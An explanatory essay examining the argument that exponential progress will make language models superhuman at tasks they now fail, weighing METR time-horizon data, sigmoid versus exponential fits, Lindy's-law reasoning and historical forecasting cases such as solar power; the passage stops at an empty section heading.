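# Will exponential progress turn the present failures of language models into superhuman performance within a few years?

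## The argument and the ideas it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. These models have improved quickly since about 2020, and people disagree about what to infer from their remaining failures. A common argument is that the models improve exponentially, so within a few years they will beat every human at the tasks they fail today. This is an extrapolation argument, because it extends a past trend beyond the last data point. Its supporters cite earlier failures that went away, often unreliable arithmetic.

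*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how OpenAI's new model GPT-3 did on ten arithmetic tests. Each test had 2,000 random problems, and only exact answers counted. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% with three digits, about 25% with four and about 10% with five. It scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. Its wrong answers often left out a carried 1. Part of the trouble was that language models take in text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that this splits large numbers into unpredictable pieces.

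Results were little better in 2021. *Show Your Work* (2021) trained models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models that had to answer immediately failed completely, while the larger models that wrote out the steps of long addition had some success. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) of 8,500 grade-school math problems. Even the largest models did poorly on it.

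By 2025 language models had become better at arithmetic, but they still had weaknesses. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight frontier models (the most capable models at a given date, such as GPT-3 in 2020 or GPT-5 in 2025) on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly. Multiplying or dividing well took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens of written reasoning per calculation, and models that wrote little or no reasoning did very badly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that the models people use today often pass larger calculations to a software tool and still make mistakes. Five small models without tools got between 25% and 61% of their multiplication problems right, none of which went beyond three digits by four.

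Language models' failures at arithmetic mostly went away, but partly because the models began to write out their working and use a calculator. This improvement therefore doesn't prove what a rising trend will do on its own.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier and was now starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He inferred that if exponential progress continued, which he called "not certain", AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most.

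### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some measure of capability grows exponentially.
2. It will keep growing that way for several years.
3. The growth reaches the task in question.
4. Human performance is a finite mark on the scale, with room above it.

The conclusion is that models will pass the best humans at that task within those several years. This follows if all four premises hold, so the dispute is about the premises, each of which relies on unstated technical ideas.

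### Exponentials, ceilings and scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Kucharski gives two rules of thumb in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period gives roughly the number of periods it takes to double, so something that grows by 6% a month doubles in about a year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. For AI, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a doubling time of about seven months, which means growth of more than three times in a year and more than 1,000 times in six years.

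The argument gets its force from how quickly repeated doubling closes a large gap. Suppose the best human experts are at level H on some scale, models are at level M, and the models' level doubles every d months. The models then catch up after d × log₂(H/M) months. If the experts' level is 1,000 times the models', a seven-month doubling time closes the gap in a little under six years. If it is 2,000 times, closing the gap takes seven months more. The size of today's gap therefore hardly matters, and objecting only that models are hopeless at the task now does not answer the argument.

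If M is zero, however, the formula gives no date. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes the related point that extrapolation tends to work for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, but works badly for tasks they cannot do at all. For those tasks he prefers to reason from their intrinsic difficulty, using things like the computing power of the human brain and the supply of training data. He expects faster and broader progress than most extrapolators do, so his criticism of their method gives sceptics little support.

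The quantity that doubles cannot be a test score, because accuracy stops at 100%. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a bounded measure cannot show whether growth is exponential. Scores tend to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) explains this shape using an epidemic. Cases multiply while nearly everyone is still healthy, and growth fades once hardly anyone is left to infect. In a town of 10,000 people, for example, the number of cases cannot double from 8,000. The curve's inflection point is where it stops steepening and begins to flatten.

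The same progress can look exponential or sigmoid depending on the units. In a hypothetical series of models, the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every six months. The log-odds are the logarithm of those odds, here to base 2.

| Year | Odds of success | Log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | −4 | 6% |
| 1 | 1/4 | −2 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
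| 3 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 64 | 6 | 98% |

The odds grow exponentially, quadrupling every year, so the log-odds rise in a straight line and accuracy follows a sigmoid with its inflection point in year 2. Accuracy rises by only four points in the last year, so someone who tracks only accuracy may decide that progress has stalled, even though the odds quadrupled again.

By year 5 this imaginary test is nearly saturated. A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates strong models. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition in 2020, so a far better model could not have scored higher. Scores can therefore flatten because models have reached the limit of the test or because they have reached a limit in their own ability, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

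The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* extends this worry by arguing that we can call something "10x better", or call its growth exponential, only if we measure it on a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Nobody has found a true zero for capability in general, which is a serious problem for premise 1 if "capability" means anything broader than a particular measurement.

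The measurement most people have in mind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon at 50% as about four minutes, which means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes. The time the model itself takes is not counted. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein summarises the idea as a question: how long are the tasks that a model can complete?

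Minutes have a true zero and no ceiling, so it makes sense to speak of a time horizon doubling. But Nguyen and Fithian stress that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the physical quantities behind Moore's law, and it depends on the particular set of software tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* goes from its seven-month doubling to systems "over 1000 times as capable", which is more than the measure supports. For GPT-4, a factor of 1,000 would mean software tasks of about 67 hours instead of four minutes. It would not show how well the model plans a school timetable or judges a short story. A long time horizon also does not mean that a model outperforms people, since a model that completes half of the month-long tasks it attempts may still do them worse than a good engineer would.

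### Better than which humans?

Loose talk about passing "humans" causes at least as much confusion as loose talk about exponentials. Amodei's essay uses more than one standard. Its sentence about the exponential refers to AI that is better than humans, while another passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes a hypothetical 50 million minds, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". For most chemistry, the gap between an ordinary adult and a Nobel laureate in the field is enormous.

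The lowest standard for superhuman performance is doing better than the average person. GPT-3 met it on some tasks as early as 2020, even though it got nine in ten five-digit sums wrong. It scored 65.2% on a set of analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, where the average applicant had scored 57%.

A typical expert is harder to beat. One widely used scale, by Morris and colleagues and reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2* (2024), ranks a system against skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th. "Superhuman" means that the system outperforms all humans. Sources can disagree about whether a system has reached that top level. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not even competent at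 anything else, whereas the reproduced table lists AlphaGo one level lower, as a virtuoso. There will be more room for such disagreement about legal advice, which doesn't produce a clear winner as a board game does.

"Superhuman" can also mean better than the best expert or group of experts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers the most that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This is a much higher standard than any single person's performance. The paper also distinguishes superhuman skill in a few narrow domains from superhuman intelligence across virtually all domains.

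Models can also be compared with people on cost. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI agent with teams of human experts under the same constraints, including price caps. A model can do better than people on quality but worse when cost is counted, or the reverse. The frontier models that needed up to 30,000 tokens for one division could get the right answer and still be worse value than a person with a calculator.

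"Superhuman" is most useful when it means only "better than the best human experts at the stated task", regardless of price. A model that only beats an average applicant or a typical professional meets a lower standard, and it is clearer to say so.

Fixing the word's meaning makes premise 4 easier to test. The premise holds for games like Go, where play can keep improving past the level of any champion, but not for accuracy at two-digit addition, where a careful adult is already close to 100% and a model can only be faster or cheaper. Most tasks that people care about probably leave some room to improve on the best human performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that there is no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point for progress. This helps the extrapolation argument, since there is then no particular reason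 to expect a rising curve to stop at our level. But the same passage also denies that we should expect the most capable systems to be good at the same range of tasks as humans, which counts against premise 3.

### Where the positions part

Some people think the extrapolation holds and accept all four premises, though they are usually less than certain about premise 2, that the growth will last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that we can't tell from this when one will flatten. It concludes that someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has.

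Others think growth will slow first, so they reject premise 2 without disputing premises 3 and 4. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data in February 2026 and found that the inflection point had already passed, so they also doubt that premise 1 describes the most recent years. Their title might suggest a stronger claim, but they still call continued exponential improvement plausible.

The remaining camp thinks progress will stay uneven. Its members can accept premises 1 and 2, at least for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as code with tests. They reject premise 3, that the growth extends to whatever task one has in mind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. METR's own November 2026 update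 gives them some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Premise 4 is also harder to support for open-ended work, because without an agreed score it is hard to say how well the best human performs.

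A person can doubt both premise 2 and premise 3, but different evidence bears on each doubt. If a new model falls on METR's exponential curve, that is evidence against the view that growth is already slowing. It is much weaker evidence against the view that progress is uneven, because the curve is based on software tasks.

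## The case that weak tasks will become superhuman

People who accept the extrapolation argument answer the worry that progress is uneven by pointing out that language models have gained abilities earlier models lacked altogether, as well as improving at things they could already do. In 2021 they could write short snippets of code, which a person had to check for errors. By 2025 they could write working programs on their own, so anyone who assumed in 2021 that future models would write better prose but remain useless to programmers was wrong.

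On this view, the prediction that today's weaknesses will last is bolder than it sounds. For models to become superhuman at coding and mathematics but never be any good at planning a company's strategy, they would have to stop picking up new kinds of skill, and they have picked up many since 2020. A charity that starts a five-year project today and assigns people to whatever models now do badly may find by the third year that it has divided up the work wrongly.

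### New skills as well as better ones

Erdil supports this claim with a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. Question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics do not appear in it. Erdil also cites an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to do well at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. Soon afterwards, neural networks learned from examples to do many things for which nobody could write rules.

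Erdil most recently criticized a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that language models could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed automation would pay for itself in about 23% of that work, where it would cut costs by about 15%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.69%. Each number describes the AI of the early 2020s, so the estimate assumes that models never learn to do other kinds of work. Erdil finds it reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better", but he expects future systems to do many things that current ones can't do at all.

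These cases suggest that assuming AI's set of skills will stay fixed is a bad default. They are much weaker evidence about whether any particular weakness will disappear, because Erdil wrote his list in 2025 and filled it with abilities that AI had gained by then. A fairer test would take a list written in 2016 of everything AI could not do and count how many of those things models have since mastered.

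For tasks that models cannot yet do, Erdil argues from the human brain, which proves that a physical system with limited resources can do them. He thinks four things would be enough to build a neural network that does the same:

- about 10¹⁵ calculations per second while the network runs
- about 10²⁴ calculations to train it, which is roughly what a brain performs in 30 years
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
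- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

In his view developers already have the first three for most tasks, so only the algorithm is missing.

Erdil then estimates the chance of finding it by 2030. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm using at most about 10⁴⁵ calculations, and AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between the developers' total and evolution's. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 or so powers of ten, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

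In March 2025, even an author who expects fast progress therefore gave a starting estimate of only 10% to 20% for human-level AI by 2030. The human brain also shows only that human-level performance is possible, so the argument doesn't establish that AI can exceed it.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, complained in his September 2025 post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that people judge AI by its current mistakes and overlook how fast it is improving. According to the podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he reasons that if the length of task that models can complete doubles every three to four months, agents will work alone for a full day by 2026 and reach expert level across a broad range of work by 2027.

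The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares this with the early weeks of Covid, when news reports reassured readers that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. People who looked at how quickly cases were doubling made much better predictions. The post adds that anything that doubles twice a year grows by a factor of a million in a decade, but it gives the doubling time for AI as seven months, which produces a factor of about 145,000. The extra month reduces the ten-year growth factor about sevenfold. The post concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid.

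A worked example shows why the argument is appealing. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. A model with a time horizon of one hour needs 11 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The table shows how long this takes at the older figure of seven months per doubling and at 3.6 months, which is within Schrittwieser's range. A later section looks at how well measurements support either speed.

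| Time horizon today | Doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.0 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 36 seconds | 17.6 | 5.3 years | 10.3 years |

The last row is for a task on which models are 100 times weaker than in the row above. They fail at most things in it that take a person more than a minute. But a hundredfold gap is only 6.6 doublings, so the weak task lags behind the strong one by about two years at the faster speed and four at the slower.

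The calculation assumes that models improve at the weak task at the same rate as at the strong one. If the weak task's doubling time is twice as long, the waits in the last row become 10.6 and 20.5 years. The lag is also no longer fixed, because the gap between the two tasks widens every month. Slow improvement at the weak task would therefore undermine the argument, even though a large gap alone does not.

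### How long a trend should last

The calculation also depends on the growth continuing for long enough. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the best way to judge this is to understand what produces the trend, as an epidemiologist does with an infection. For people who lack that understanding, its default is Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

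The essay illustrates this with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, it probably erupts often, and an eruption within the hour is likely. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had earlier turned the same intuition into a formula. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, a 25% chance that we are in the first quarter, and so on. A trend that has lasted t years will last at least s more only if we are now in the first t/(t+s) of its life, so the probability that it will is t/(t+s).

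The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is then 7/9, or 78%.

The essay calls the seven further years both an average and a median, but *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the two cannot both equal the trend's age. Under the t/(t+s) formula, the median remaining life equals the age, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to equal the age, the chance of survival must be the square of t/(t+s). A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, rather than 22%, and its median remaining life falls to just under three years. The essay's 22% is therefore right only if seven years is the median.

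Ord also explains why the rule can work for things that do not get sturdier with age. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so our estimate of its remaining life should grow. The effect disappears if the yearly risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. AI progress could face that kind of rising risk if each further year of growth costs several times as much as the last. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* reports that computing power has been growing more than threefold a year.

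Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes the more basic objection that assuming the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life makes sense only while we don't know how old the thing is. Once we know its age, the forecast should depend on what we already believe about how long such things last. To test this, Caves picked the six of his colleagues' dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its current age. Gott's formula gives every dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

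Caves still accepts the formula as the best available bet when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. It fails for dogs because we know how long they live. AI is somewhere in between, since there is no table of lifespans for technological booms, but people know roughly how long data centres take to build and what they cost. The essay says that forecasters who study these things expect that scaling can continue at its current pace for another few years. It offers the formula to readers who distrust such forecasts, and the 22% is reasonable for someone who knows nothing more.

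Even that person has to choose a start date. Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the main advances that led to today's models. They include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason in writing in 2024. Each is a defensible starting point. The table applies the formula to each of these dates and to the essay's own choice of 2019, counting to 2026. The last two columns use the time needed to get from one hour to 2,000 hours at each of the two speeds.

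| Trend starts in | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 3.3 years | Lasts 6.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11% | 83% | 71% |
| 2017 | 18% | 73% | 58% |
| 2019 | 22% | 68% | 52% |
| 2022 | 33% | 55% | 38% |
| 2024 | 50% | 38% | 24% |

The essay's choice is in the middle, and nothing in the formula favours it. The start date also has to match the trend in question, which by the essay's own account should be counted from the last time the trend changed shape. Someone who thinks the doubling time fell to 3.6 months around 2024 is relying on a two-year-old trend and should use the 38% in the bottom row instead of the 68% that goes with 2019. The same forecast can't combine the apparent durability of the long trend with the speed of the recent one. However, the formula gives the chance of any change, including another acceleration.

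### Were the examples chosen because they fit?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also argues from three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten long before it did. Two have nothing to do with AI, and the third is the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which the next section covers.

Solar power is the better documented of the two. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with the projections the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the agency's main scenario, the world keeps installing the same amount of solar each year. Installations have grown instead, so each new edition's projection is another flat line that starts from a higher figure. The 2018 edition even projected a decline, to 90 gigawatts a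 year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 664 gigawatts in 2025, according to industry figures reported in GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*.

Commercial forecasters made the same mistake. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. Annual installations had passed that range by 2021.

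But the essay goes too far when it says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. By GreentechLead's figures, growth in annual installations slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. A few months after the essay appeared, forecasters concluded that installations were falling. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, down from 634 in 2025 by its own count, the first fall in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF had this time been too optimistic, and cut its forecast for the year from 649 gigawatts in August to 556 in November, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

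Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, and 547 gigawatts is six times the level that the 2018 scenario gave for 2035, so the essay's main point about solar still holds. But the fall had an identifiable cause, a 2025 rule change in China that required solar producers to sell on the open market at much lower prices. An analyst who knew about that change had better information than one who knew only how long the trend had lasted.

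The evidence on birth rates is weaker. The essay shows United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection shows the decline levelling off, but the actual rate then keeps falling as before. The essay says South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. It doesn't count how many countries fit the pattern and how many don't. A falling birth rate is also an odd model for growing capability, because it can't go below zero.

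The essay presents these cases as a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", so they were openly selected as mistakes. They show that experts can repeatedly predict a flattening too early, but not how often this happens. The IEA's forecasting record looks better or worse depending on which example is chosen. According to pv magazine's summary, a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency greatly underestimated solar but projected total energy demand largely correctly.

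It is just as easy to collect exponentials that did end. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, give several from computing:

- **Processor speed.** The clock speed of processors stopped growing exponentially in 2004.
- **Memory chips.** Capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then slowed until it only doubled between 2006 and 2010.
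- **Hard drives.** The cost of storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices were fairly flat for the next few years.

The first case gives some support to extrapolation, because the number of transistors on a chip and the computing power that a dollar could buy both kept growing after clock speed stalled. Engineers had found another way to improve computers. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record. Jet engines replaced propellers, and each generation of jet engine reached its limit before a better one replaced it. Eventually no better engine followed, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since.

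Testing many trends by the same method avoids relying on hand-picked examples. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies. They went back to earlier points in each record, extended the trend using only the data up to then, and measured the error. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless. This supports extrapolation better than the examples of solar power and birth rates do, because it counts the failures too. It is a limited guide to AI, though, since Farmer and Lafond studied only costs and their errors grew the further ahead they forecast. Rates of change also varied so much that a reliable trend in one technology is no guide to another. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, nuclear power became two or three times more expensive, and the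 price of coal had no long-term trend in 150 years.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why people so often predict a flattening too soon. The early part of an S-shaped curve shows how fast it is growing but gives almost no information about where it will stop. When analysts fit a sigmoid to early data, the fit tends to put the inflection point close to the present. For decades, forecasters using this method have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production. A paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid would infect about 14 million people in total, but a year later the true number was already more than ten times higher.

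This is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses a fitted curve to predict when AI progress will end, but it doesn't show that the end is far away. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Before that point, even someone with perfect data couldn't tell whether a curve was about to bend or would grow another thousandfold.

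### What the argument has to assume

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. They should either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject the default. That is a fair reply to "never", but the extrapolation argument also makes a dated prediction about a particular task, and the same default gives it only modest support. For the task on which models are 100 times weaker, with the trend starting in 2019, the chance that growth lasts long enough to reach 2,000 hours is 57% at the faster speed and 40% at the slower. Those figures cover only premise 2, that the trend survives. The task must also improve as fast as software does, and a model that can finish a year's work must then do it better than the best human experts.

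None of these texts proves that performance on a given weak task will keep pace with overall progress. The history of new skills shows that models will probably learn to do things they can't do now, but not which things or when. Erdil expects AI to catch up with people first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people a very efficient way of doing the task. By that reasoning, AI should catch up early in scientific work and late in perception and movement. A model might outdo the best chemists at interpreting an experiment long before a robot could handle the glassware as well as a laboratory technician.

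## The case that growth will slow first

Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's own data to question premise 2, that the exponential growth will last. They say the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". They also say they only want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their curves still include dates, so they can be tested against the performance of later models.

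### A sigmoid through METR's data

METR draws an exponential through the time horizons of frontier models. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid to the 50% time horizons of 15 models that were each among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid has three adjustable numbers: its ceiling, its steepness and the date of its inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, more than five months before the newest model in the set.

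A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point also implies a ceiling. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). The curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which makes its ceiling about 200 minutes.

The sigmoid fits the 15 models closely, with a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the curve and the measurements) of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These numbers make sense only if the gaps are in minutes, in which case their square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

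This is much weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it looks. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this number, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also measured how well the curves fit the same 15 models used to draw them, which favours a curve with three adjustable numbers over one with two.

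Squared errors in minutes also give nearly all the weight to the longest time horizons. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188 to the total before averaging, while a 10% miss on GPT-4's four minutes adds 0.16. A curve could get every model before 2024 badly wrong in percentage terms and still score well. The score therefore mostly measures how well each curve fits the last few models, and those models don't settle whether growth is sigmoid or exponential. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the time horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes. That rise is nearly a straight line, as expected in the middle of a sigmoid, but an exponential with a doubling time of six and a half months would also produce it.

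### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' other model is based on the idea that recent growth came from two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data, greater size and better general training. The other is reasoning, the practice of training models to work through problems in writing, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They think base models stopped improving quickly because making them larger had become too expensive, and reasoning then became the source of growth.

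The two-part model turns this into a formula for the time horizon h of a model that came out on date d:

1. Base capability, b(d), follows a sigmoid.
2. Reasoning capability, r(d), follows another sigmoid with its own steepness and inflection point.
3. The two multiply: h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)), where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that the fit has to find. For a model that doesn't reason in writing, the bracket equals 1 and only base capability counts.

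The fit puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared.

Two technologies that each level off can look like one unbroken exponential when their effects multiply. In the invented example below, base capability doubles every year until year 4, then stops growing. Reasoning contributes nothing until year 4, then doubles every year until year 8.

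| Year | Base capability | Reasoning factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 256 |

By year 8 the product has doubled eight times in a row, and the product column alone doesn't show that one source of growth ran out in year 4 or that the other is about to. Real sigmoids flatten gradually, so there would be some warning, but perhaps not much.

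Ge and colleagues also prove a result about the product of any number, k, of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the earliest inflection point, all the sigmoids grow exponentially and their growth rates add, so the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each sigmoid then levels off after passing its inflection point, so with three of them the product's growth rate falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1, and finally to almost zero. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

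This theorem fits their account less well than the invented example does. It describes growth that slows each time a component matures, but the growth METR measured sped up around 2024. For growth to continue at a steady exponential rate, let alone a faster one, new technologies have to arrive late and start from almost nothing, as reasoning did, and the growth ends if they stop arriving.

Ge and colleagues point out that anyone who extends METR's trend line is in effect predicting that new breakthroughs will keep coming. That prediction is reasonable, because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but the trend does not guarantee it. They leave experts in the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

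The fit itself adds little support. The two-part model has a mean squared error of 204, better than METR's 340, but it uses six adjustable numbers to fit 15 language models. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which base capability and reasoning grow exponentially. Its error was 2,875, which they take as a sign that sigmoids are more plausible. But METR's curve is a special case of this exponential version, with γ₂ close to zero, so the exponential version could have had an error of about 340. It did worse because it was fitted to predict successes and failures on individual tasks, not to minimise the error in minutes. These errors therefore can't be used to decide which shape is right.

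Some evidence also counts against the claim that base models had levelled off. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out any reasoning. This time horizon doubled roughly every year, which is slower than METR's trend, as Ge and colleagues would expect, but far from a plateau. The test is imperfect, because an average over several years could hide a recent slowdown, and training a model to reason in writing may also improve what it can do without writing.

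### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues' warning about fitting sigmoids to early data follows from the formula. A sigmoid with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection date t₀ is

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Well before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 from the denominator makes almost no difference. The result is an ordinary exponential, K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which can be rewritten as (K × e^(−r × t₀)) × e^(rt). The ceiling K and the inflection date t₀ appear only in the first bracket, so early data can determine the value of that bracket but not K or t₀ separately.

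Doubling a sigmoid's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the early curve. If the doubling time is seven months, a sigmoid with a ceiling of three hours has nearly the same early section as one with a ceiling of about 3,000 hours whose inflection point comes ten doublings, or nearly six years, later. AI would be a useful assistant for an afternoon's programming at the lower ceiling, but could attempt projects that take a person more than a year at the higher one.

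The two kinds of curve do separate eventually. The table compares a sigmoid with the exponential that it resembles at the start.

| Point on the sigmoid | Sigmoid as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before the inflection point | 97% |
| 3 doubling times before | 89% |
| 1 doubling time before | 67% |
| At the inflection point | 50% |
| 2 doubling times after | 20% |

In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. So even at the inflection point, the gap between the curves is only as large as the usual uncertainty about a single model. Results from several successive models would show the slowdown more clearly, but by then it would probably have already happened.

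*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running web list of estimates, says one reason not to fit a logistic curve is that small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Results from two groups support this. METR's earlier sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues, with a few more models, put it in the past.

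METR calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This goes too far, since by METR's own reasoning a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits the data about as well as an exponential. Ge and colleagues are more careful, writing that data alone cannot exclude either possibility.

### What later models did to the curves

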